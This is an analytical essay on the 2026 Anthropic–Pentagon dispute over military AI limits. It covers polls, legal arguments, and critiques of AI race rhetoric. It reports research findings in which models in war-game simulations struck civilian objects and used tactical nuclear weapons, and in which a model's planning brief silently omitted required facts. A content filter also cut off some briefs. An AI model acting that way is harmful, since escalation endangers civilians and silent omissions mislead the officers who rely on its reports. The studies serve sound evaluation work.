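Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that sellers of technology often restrict its use, for example by region or industry, and that the quarrel could be seen as a simple contract dispute. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025, when it awarded the company a $200 million contract, but it asked for different terms after Hegseth's memorandum. Rosen points out that it could have ended the contract or invited new bids. Instead, in early March 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and the government uses it to exclude the supplier from defense procurement. A federal judge set the designation aside in August.

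Thayer replies that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument works well against a vendor that raises new objections once the military has come to depend on it, but less well against limits the Pentagon agreed to at the start, because officials chose to depend on a product whose restrictions they knew.

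A defender of the Pentagon could answer that nobody had thought hard about those terms. *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes Anthropic's usage policy as an off-the-shelf document, the kind companies usually write for businesses and individuals. But Anthropic had been making exceptions to that policy for government agencies since 2024, so the two sides could have drafted more suitable terms.

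AFPI's worry about a private veto would be much more serious if the military had no other supplier to turn to. The Pentagon was completing its agreement with OpenAI as it shut Anthropic out, so Anthropic's refusal deprived the military of one product but left officials free to pursue the same uses with another. If every capable developer refused the same uses, officials would have no alternative, and the industry would in effect be making military policy.

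Punishing a company for refusing also weakens the government's argument. Rosen reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentators saw the dispute as proof that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of tying civilian industry to its armed forces, is an advantage the United States lacks. Anyone who wants democracies to lead because they are freer has some reason to let companies in those democracies refuse.

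### Secret uses and missing laws

Voters can't punish officials for decisions they never hear about, and much military and intelligence work is classified. Hegseth's memorandum refers to classified annexes containing further initiatives he wanted to accelerate. Rosen adds that existing law leaves significant gaps on both AI-enabled domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, which could include the directive's rules on testing, although Hegseth did not mention the directive. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards in private, under time pressure and without congressional oversight.

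AI may also weaken accountability inside the chain of command. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University agree with the government that commanders should remain responsible for decisions. But they observe that AI systems filter what commanders see and which options they consider, and that the faster pace changes how political leaders control the use of force. A general can answer to Congress for a strike even if he had little part in choosing which targets were shortlisted.

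The Pentagon denied that it wanted the disputed uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in late February 2026 that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Washington Examiner's piece concludes that a lawful-use clause already gave Anthropic, on paper, the protection it was asking for. If so, it is puzzling that the Pentagon would not write the two limits down. Officials may have objected less to the limits than to letting a vendor interpret them. Parnell's statement described what current officials want. Their successors may want something else, and lawyers disagree about what the law would let them do.

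The government's more general answer is that secrecy and weak laws are poor reasons to hand the decision to a company. Voters have even less control over a vendor than over the Pentagon, and vendors' contracts can be secret too. If the rules are too loose, Congress should tighten them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, reach a similar conclusion, though they warn against assuming that either side is acting in the public interest. They think the Pentagon should build the strongest force it can within the law, and that if the public finds some uses unacceptable, it should demand new legal restrictions on them. They would also strengthen the legal protections around procurement, so that the government could not so easily dictate when a company gives way.

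But Congress is slow, and the two sides still disagree about what should happen until it acts. The government holds that the executive may do whatever current law allows until Congress changes it. A developer's limits could block a few uses in the meantime, but a private company would choose which ones.

### Congress, the courts and the president

"Elected officials" is a loose description of who sets the limits. The president appointed Hegseth and the Senate confirmed him, while Congress makes the laws and judges can stop the executive from breaking them. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) accepts that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power over supply-chain risks, but notes that Congress also prescribed procedures and conditions for using it. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs.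 Department of War* (2026), from several charter members of the legal association, goes further and calls the designation unlawful retaliation.

Many Americans don't think the president's decision alone is enough, at least for starting a war. In a March poll by Economist/YouGov (2026), 56% said Trump should have sought authorization from Congress before ordering strikes on Iran, and 28% disagreed.

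AFPI does not claim that the president is above review. Thayer agreed with the judge who ruled for Anthropic that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". The lawful-use clause also lets Congress and the courts set limits, since a new statute or ruling changes what is lawful and therefore what the clause permits. And the fact that the president is only one part of a democracy doesn't make Anthropic another part. This is a convincing defense of the clause, but it doesn't defend the designation, where the complaint was that the executive had ignored limits set by Congress.

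### What Americans told pollsters

If accountability to the public decides who should set the limits, public opinion ought to matter too, although officials can reply that they answer to elections, not polls. Pollsters asked about the dispute in four surveys while it was in the news. Morning Consult conducted the *Flash Survey* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and did the interviews for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. Economist/YouGov asked about military AI in the same poll as the Iran question, and Change Research ran *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

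| Poll, dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 25; 1,976 adults, ±2 points | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access "to ensure national security"? | May restrict 53%; full access 29% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 6–8; 2,200 adults, ±2 points | What should the government do if a company refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons? | Negotiate limits or safeguards 41%; require the company to allow the uses 12%; ban it from doing business in the US 16%; not sure 31% |
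| Economist/YouGov, March 6–9; 1,563 adult citizens, ±3.4 points | Should the military be able to use AI tools "any way it wants", or should companies be able to restrict military use? | Any way it wants 25%; companies may restrict 44%; not sure 32% |
| Change Research, March 8–12; 1,541 registered voters, ±2.6 points | What should happen if a company doesn't want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | Company decides 42%; the two work out a compromise 23%; military may use any important US-made technology 17% |

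More people sided with companies than with the military in each poll that offered that choice. But no pollster in the table tested the government's actual position, that the military may use AI for any *lawful* purpose. "Any way it wants" and "full access" both sound broader than that. So does "unrestricted access", the wording in a poll of 1,251 likely voters by Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group. In that poll, 53% opposed letting the government compel such access to AI for military operations, and 66% opposed it for analyzing citizens' personal data. No question in the table offered Congress as the body that should decide. When Change Research let people answer "something else", many of them called for congressional oversight.

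Opinion differs sharply by party. In the Economist/YouGov poll, Democrats favored companies' right to restrict by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favored the military by 47% to 24% (YouGov, 2026). The gap seems to grow when a question names the people involved. Morning Consult found that 65% of Republicans thought technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagrees. But when Change Research described the dispute and named Hegseth, 62% of Republicans sided with him and 14% with Anthropic. One Republican respondent compared Anthropic to a fork maker who forbids customers to use its forks right-handed. Among all voters polled by Change Research, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth.

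People agree much more about the uses themselves. Morning Consult found that 79% of adults, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans, want a human to make the final decision on any use of lethal force. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on telephone interviews with 1,397 randomly selected adults in March, found that 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, while 36% supported it. Respondents were almost evenly split on its use in surveillance "for security purposes", with 45% in favor and 44% opposed, though that phrase doesn't specify who would be under surveillance. In the same poll, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

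These views may not be settled. In late February, 56% of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Trust in the military has also fallen. The *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (Reagan Institute, 2026), conducted just after the November midterms, found the lowest confidence in the military since the survey began, though the military still ranked first among the institutions listed. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in it fell from 70% in 2018 to 41%, according to *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026). AI companies did no better than the military when Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most to make decisions about AI. Of those surveyed, 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, and 25% were not sure.

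## The case for defense work with a few fixed limits

Dario Amodei shares the other developers' view that democracies must lead in AI, and he accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But he thinks a developer should refuse a few uses, no matter who the customer is or how much they would pay. Developers call these limits red lines.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, because people need them for protection against autocracies but they might also turn on their own citizens. Of the actors that worried him, he ranked these democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party. He called mass propaganda and domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate" uses of AI. He found fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on grand strategy harder to judge because democracies have legitimate uses for both,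 so he asked for caution and safeguards.

From December 2025 to March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarized them in the August ruling for Anthropic, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In the essay, Amodei had put propaganda on a par with surveillance and treated autonomous weapons as one of the harder cases, but Anthropic held out over autonomous weapons and not over propaganda.

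Anthropic gave both technical and ethical reasons for the limits. On January 15, Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. Anthropic also maintained that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Engineers can test a claim about how models fail, but better models would not settle whether a use of AI damages democracy.

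### When lawful surveillance becomes cheap

The first argument starts from the cost of surveillance. Some kinds have been legal for years but did little harm because nobody could afford the staff to make sense of the results. Amodei's example is a government that records every conversation held in public, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. Until recently the recordings would have been nearly useless, but AI could transcribe them all, compare them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

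A second example is closer to current practice. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record, such as a phone's location on a Tuesday evening, reveals little, but AI can combine millions of them into a full account of a person's life, and do this for everyone at once.

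Amodei also worries that such a system needs few people to run it. Autocrats have always depended on others to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. American law adds protections such as the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army to enforce the law at home. He fears that a small group with powerful AI could get around these laws and subordinates who refuse orders.

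A lawful-use clause does not protect against surveillance that is already legal. The argument's weak point is the word "mass". Investigators can have good reasons to use purchased data, and Amodei's statement does not specify how many people an agency may look at before an inquiry becomes mass surveillance.

Amodei does not claim that a company should settle such questions permanently. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment, and in his later policy essay he called on legislators to stop agencies from buying their way around privacy protections. On this view, Anthropic's red line is a stopgap until legislators update the law.

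In the emails, Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Better models might fix that problem, but the main argument gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can infer more from the same records.

### Whether models are reliable enough to decide on lethal force

Amodei's case against autonomous weapons is much more conditional. In his February statement, he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to American defense. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

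Researchers published at least five relevant studies between October 2025 and October 2026. The studies used simulations and written exercises to test how models choose targets, handle crises and analyze military problems, and none put a model in charge of a real weapon.

Two of the studies measured whether models follow the law of war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, act as states in 90 simulated multi-turn crises. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law forbids. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm as the crises went on. The average score on Drinkall's scale of simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

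Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law wrote the grading checklists. Where a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a lawful course of action 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all the models' violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27%. The graders were language models, and some of them, the Claude and GPT models under test, graded their own answers.

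The results for small models may matter more for weapons, because a drone that loses its radio link can use only the computer it carries. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop. The models complied with the law only 31% to 38.5% of the time and took about half a minute per decision. Compressing them made them somewhat faster but much less lawful. The most compressed version of Llama 3.2 complied in 7.5% of cases.

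Nuclear crises are far from anything Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating over, but they show how models behave under pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 war games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline but in all of its games with one, so it would have seemed cautious to anyone who tested it only without deadlines.

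*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use, with its eight models recommending it in under 2% of answers about escalation. Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. Payne's models played many turns against an opponent that was also escalating, and a single strike at any point counted as nuclear use, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked one multiple-choice question at a time. Neither figure predicts what a model would do in a real crisis.

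The models' inconsistency is more useful evidence about their reliability. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times, shuffling the options and using settings that allowed some randomness. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. But consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

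The most recent study, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), tested twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on ordinary staff work. Each model received the documents for ten invented crises and had to write a mission analysis for each, the brief in which a military staff defines its problem before planning a solution. Experts drew up 1,257 points for grading the briefs, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of them right. Across the models, briefs included 58% of the required points that a document stated outright but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. Every model averaged at least three listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

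About six in ten of the missed requirements were plain omissions. In one case, a table in the documents named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but mentioned only "willing regional partners". The brief contained no false sentences, so a reader checking for them would not have noticed the omission.

Together the studies support Amodei's claim that current language models should not decide alone whom to kill. They are less helpful for judging how far the models fall short of soldiers, who also make mistakes, because neither Jensen and colleagues nor Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had people do the same tasks. A planning team would have needed a week or more to write a mission analysis. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but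 those models date from 2024 or before.

The studies also provide little evidence about weapons that don't use a language model, such as the Harpy drone. Amodei's reliability argument is therefore a good reason for Anthropic to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but a much weaker reason to ban such weapons altogether.

### What remains if the models improve

Models are improving quickly. On MA-Bench, where a perfect brief scores 1, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4. Letting a model reason for longer made little consistent difference, so most of the gain seems to come from better models. A developer that bases a limit on today's error rates should expect to revisit it soon.

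In his statement, Amodei does not specify an error rate at which Anthropic would drop its objection, or who would measure it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before using it. If the Pentagon one day announced that a model made fewer unlawful strikes than trained soldiers, the reliability argument would then favor autonomous weapons, since refusing to supply the model could lead to more civilian deaths.

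Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons, that there would be too few "fingers on the button", would remain even if the weapons became reliable. A president who wants to use an army against citizens needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, but a handful of people could command a fleet of drones. Greater reliability would make this worse, because the drones would also carry out unlawful orders more reliably. The same concern about democracy supports the limit on surveillance.

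It supports a narrower limit than the one Anthropic defended in 2026. In the later essay, Amodei proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police. For other uses, he suggested that judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or that developers might train the systems to respond to court orders and legislation. None of these measures would stop the Pentagon from using such weapons against a foreign army. If models became reliable enough and Congress created the safeguards, Anthropic would have no stated reason to refuse that work.

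A new law could remove the case for a limit on domestic surveillance, but better models would not. If Congress restricted the purchase and bulk analysis of personal data, a lawful-use clause would exclude what the law forbade, and Anthropic would have less need for its own rule.

### The Pentagon's objection

The Pentagon had denied wanting either use, which would make the two limits unnecessary. But its spokesman and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. The spokesman called it illegal, while Amodei was worried about the forms that are legal, so an official could sincerely rule out illegal surveillance and still buy location data in bulk.

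Pete Hegseth's main complaint was about control. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Michael later gave an example in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If they did propose this, it was a bad idea, because no commander under attack could wait for a company to decide.

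The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. It also found that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it is in use. This largely answers the America First Policy Institute's fear, raised in its brief, that a vendor might interfere during an operation. But it also means Anthropic has to trust the Pentagon to respect the limits.

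Unplanned refusals are a more realistic problem. In the MA-Bench tests, a content filter cut off nine briefs by Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model, mid-sentence, including every brief it attempted for one of the ten crises. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records risk scores but cannot block an answer. Developers can evidently keep a written limit without adding a filter that might block an answer an officer urgently needs.

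Amodei added that, as far as he knew, the two limits had never slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The court record is consistent with this. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, and the company said it had heard only praise for Claude's performance from government customers. These facts show that the limits did little to hinder the military in 2024 and 2025, but not how much a ban on autonomous weapons would hinder it in a war against an enemy that used them.

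### Support from outside the company

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating the risks of AI, including "catastrophic misuse". Several trade associations of government contractors also filed a brief. They said their members had lost contracts and warned that they could face similar treatment without any findings or process.

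Both briefs oppose the punishment, but that doesn't mean they support the limits. A contractor can defend Anthropic's right to refuse a contract term and still think the refusal foolish. Judge Lin also did not rule on whether the limits were wise, and noted that the Pentagon may choose any vendor it likes. The restrictions that OpenAI reportedly negotiated on the same two subjects are better evidence that others in the industry share Anthropic's concerns. The Morning Consult poll showed that most of the public also shares the concern about lethal force.

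### What two exceptions leave open

Critics of military AI object that Anthropic refuses too little. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In his February statement, Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's current uses. Neither of the two limits stops Claude from helping to choose targets, as long as a person decides whether to strike.

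One reply, based on Amodei's reasoning, is that if democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies, they need it for exactly this kind of work. Spying on a foreign army does not help a government escape the control of its own voters the way spying on those voters might.

The reply is convincing for hostile armies but less so for foreign civilians. American agencies can collect information on people in Germany or South Korea, the kind of democracies Amodei wants in a coalition with the United States. Those people have as much to lose from AI surveillance as Americans do, and they cannot vote the American government out. In his January essay, Amodei suggested that some large-scale AI surveillance should count as a crime against humanity. That principle applies regardless of the victims' nationality, so it is broader than the limit Anthropic asked the Pentagon to accept.

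Targeting support is the hardest case for Anthropic because much of the evidence that models are unreliable comes from tests of advice and planning, the kind of work the company is willing to do. It has to argue that an officer will catch the errors before anyone fires. An officer with a day to plan can check the original reports, but one with a minute to approve a target is unlikely to notice that the model left something out.

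## The critics' case: commercial motives and race rhetoric

Some critics accept Anthropic's reasons for doing defense work and only want it to refuse more. Others doubt the reasons themselves. They make four claims, which often get mixed up:

- Developers use the language of national security to cover a business decision.
- By "democratic" they mean American, or allied with America.
- Talk of a race with China helps to create the race.
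- Each limit a company drops makes the next one easier to drop.

A reader can accept any one of these and reject the rest, and each needs its own evidence.

### Security language and business interests

The day after Google deleted its bans on weapons and surveillance work, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, urged the company to put preventing harm ahead of profit. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called the new commitments imprecise and noted that they came shortly after President Trump had overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The timing is suggestive, but there are several possible explanations for it. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, argued more bluntly that OpenAI spends far more than it earns and is courting the US military, one of the richest customers in the world, to cover the shortfall.

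The critics' better evidence is that technology companies use China to argue for policies that have little to do with defense. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu collected examples in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper she wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against a California bill on safety testing, which said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

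Liu also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Altman reportedly said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

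Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry with China, and those conclusions tend to suit their business interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Self-interest could explain these positions, but so could the views of the people each company hires. Tarun Chhabra, for example, was one of the officials who worked on the chip controls before he joined Anthropic.

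Heidy Khlaaf, the engineer who criticized OpenAI's 2024 rewrite, has since moved to the AI Now Institute, a research group, where her work raises a more technical doubt about whether commercial models serve national security at all. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) examine intelligence, surveillance and target selection, which they consider the military uses of AI that put civilians' lives at risk now. Developers train commercial models partly on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. The same information helps armies identify and track people. Attackers can sometimes recover training data by questioning a model, so an adversary could exploit it too. Connecting a model to military systems also gives attackers another way into those systems. The three conclude that governments may have to keep military AI and personal data entirely separate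 from commercial models.

If that is right, a company whose main aim was to strengthen the armed forces would not begin with the product it sells to everyone else. But Pete Hegseth asked for this product, so the choice of technology is at least as much evidence of the buyer's hurry as of the sellers' motives. The paper's main example of harm is also indirect. It blames Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems for many civilian deaths in Gaza, but acknowledges that they are not general-purpose models.

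Defenders of the developers can reply that a commercial motive doesn't make an argument false. It is a reason to have the argument checked by someone who doesn't stand to profit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star-Spangled AI* does roughly this for the economic blueprint that OpenAI published in January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office. OpenAI (2025) recalled a British law of 1865 that made someone walk ahead of every car with a red flag, and blamed such regulation for stunting the country's car industry. *Star-Spangled AI* describes the blueprint as one part policy and two parts politics, written to please the new administration by a company that had stressed the need for government oversight two years earlier. It still finds several of the proposals sound, including more information sharing between developers and security agencies.

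"Cover" may also be the wrong word, because the companies speak openly about their commercial interest. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the "national security imperative" to lead in AI was also a once-in-a-century economic opportunity. After Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, The American Prospect noted that the company had advertised a "National Security Sales" position. Anthropic evidently wants defense customers even though it refuses some of their terms.

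The critics have interests as well. The Intercept, which has published much of the reporting on OpenAI's military work, is suing the company over copyright. Transformer's main funder has close links to Anthropic and has given money to some of the think tanks that promoted the chip controls. Both outlets disclose these interests, which don't make their reporting wrong, just as OpenAI's finances don't make its view of China wrong. Liu herself acknowledges that some who warn of a race are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

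### What "democratic" means

OpenAI announced itself in 2015 as a laboratory that would benefit humanity as a whole. In The Intercept's *Whose National Security?*, Biddle (2025) compared that announcement with the company's submission to the White House ten years later, which opened with a presidential order on sustaining "America's global dominance" and did not contain the word "humanity". OpenAI asked the government to ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) and proposed that partner countries commit to "democratic principles set out by the US government". Biddle objected that the company leaves "democratic" largely undefined beyond its being American. The Internet Governance Project (2025), which studies internet policy, was harsher. It wrote that OpenAI uses alignment with democratic values to mean "using our product", and called the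 strategy neo-mercantilist because it uses trade to increase the power of the American state.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois declined to explain the change of tone to Biddle. She said that working closely with the US government was critical to the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity, and that the United States was "uniquely positioned" to shape global norms rooted in democratic values.

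A model might count as democratic because a company in a democracy built it, because voters and their representatives control how officials use it, or because it respects rights such as privacy and free expression wherever it runs. The developers assume that people will be freer if democracies lead, so their argument depends on at least one of the last two meanings. Only the first is easy to check, and American companies meet it automatically.

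Developers' dealings with undemocratic governments show which meaning of "democratic" they use in practice. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a giant data center in Abu Dhabi, as the first project of OpenAI for Countries, the program that promotes "U.S.-built democratic AI". The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, already owned a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI said it had developed the project in close coordination with the US government. That may be a good strategic reason for the project, because a Gulf state that relies on American technology is less likely to turn to China, but it is unrelated to how the Emirates treat their citizens.

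Anthropic has taken Gulf money too. In July 2025 WIRED reported on a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment, including from the Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators. He argued that a company can hardly operate on the principle that no bad person may ever profit from its success, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without the capital. He still opposed building large AI data centers in the Gulf, because that would give authoritarian governments power over the technology itself. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025.

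Amodei's distinction between profiting from AI and controlling it is consistent with the democratic-leadership argument, as long as the investors get no influence, though it is much more modest than the language of his essays. OpenAI's project is harder to reconcile with the argument because it puts computing power in an autocracy as well as sending dividends there. Defenders can point out that democracies have often needed undemocratic allies, and that Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO. This is a reasonable case for an American-led coalition, but a company that makes it should stop calling the coalition democratic.

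Khlaaf also questions whether the companies behave democratically at home. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), written with her colleague Sarah Myers West, draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought President Truman had been right to use the atomic bomb, but he held that experts in a democracy should measure a danger and leave elected representatives, regulators and the public to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the everyday risks that people already tolerate. No legislature has set such a limit for military AI. Khlaaf and West argue that developers have substituted their own judgments, using an arms race as the excuse, and that this is closer to autocratic habits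 than to the values the companies claim to defend.

Hegseth would agree that engineers shouldn't decide what risks are acceptable, though he drew the opposite lesson. The argument counts against Anthropic as well as its rivals, because Amodei's judgment that models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also a technologist's decision about acceptable risk. Amodei can answer that a company that withholds a product imposes no new danger on the public. That is true if the military would otherwise use an ordinary weapon controlled by a soldier, but less clear if it would use another company's model.

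### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Academic criticism of race language is older than ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They warned that either could tempt developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and suggested framing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

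In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS questioned whether the term "arms race" is accurate. He used the scholar Michael Wallace's definition, under which two comparable rivals drive up each other's military spending by more than 10% a year, compared with a historical norm of 4% to 5%. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7% of its budget, which Scharre judged far too little to qualify. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", which the side that learns to use the technology best will win.

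A small share of the budget can still grow quickly. According to Transformer, whose figures evidently count something narrower, the Pentagon's AI funding request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31% a year, well above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace was measuring total military spending, and a small program can double without adding much to that total. Scharre's conclusion is probably still right, though the budget share alone doesn't establish it.

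Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", for a situation in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, its rival must automate too or risk being too slow, and both may end up with less control over a war than either wanted. Rushed development is a separate danger. While developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, the US military was under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Fear of a foreign rival creates the same kind of pressure, though no rival had set the V-22's schedule. Scharre therefore advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", but not to stay out of military AI, a step he compared to unilateral disarmament.

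More recent work examines whether China is pursuing the same goal. In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a US-China race for AI dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West. Liu adds evidence from Chinese policy. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence, and add that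 neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy seen in the nuclear arms race.

Not everyone is persuaded by the critics. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, though with much less money than their American competitors. Public plans are also weak evidence of what a secretive government intends.

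Even if the critics are right about AGI, their point weakens some versions of the developers' case much more than others. Amodei expects the most advanced models to decide the military balance, so whether China is trying to build them matters to his argument. Alex Karp's argument requires only an adversary that is building AI weapons. China could ignore superintelligence, put ordinary AI into its drones, ships and supply depots, and still be a formidable opponent. If Scharre is right that adoption matters most, China's practical approach might even make it a stronger opponent.

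Rival military programs also exist, however Americans describe them. Researchers linked to China's army were adapting Llama for intelligence work by 2024, and Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used AI to guide drones on long-distance strikes, according to Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication. In 2017, China announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Liu dates American fears of losing a race to that announcement, so American rhetoric about a race cannot have caused China's plan.

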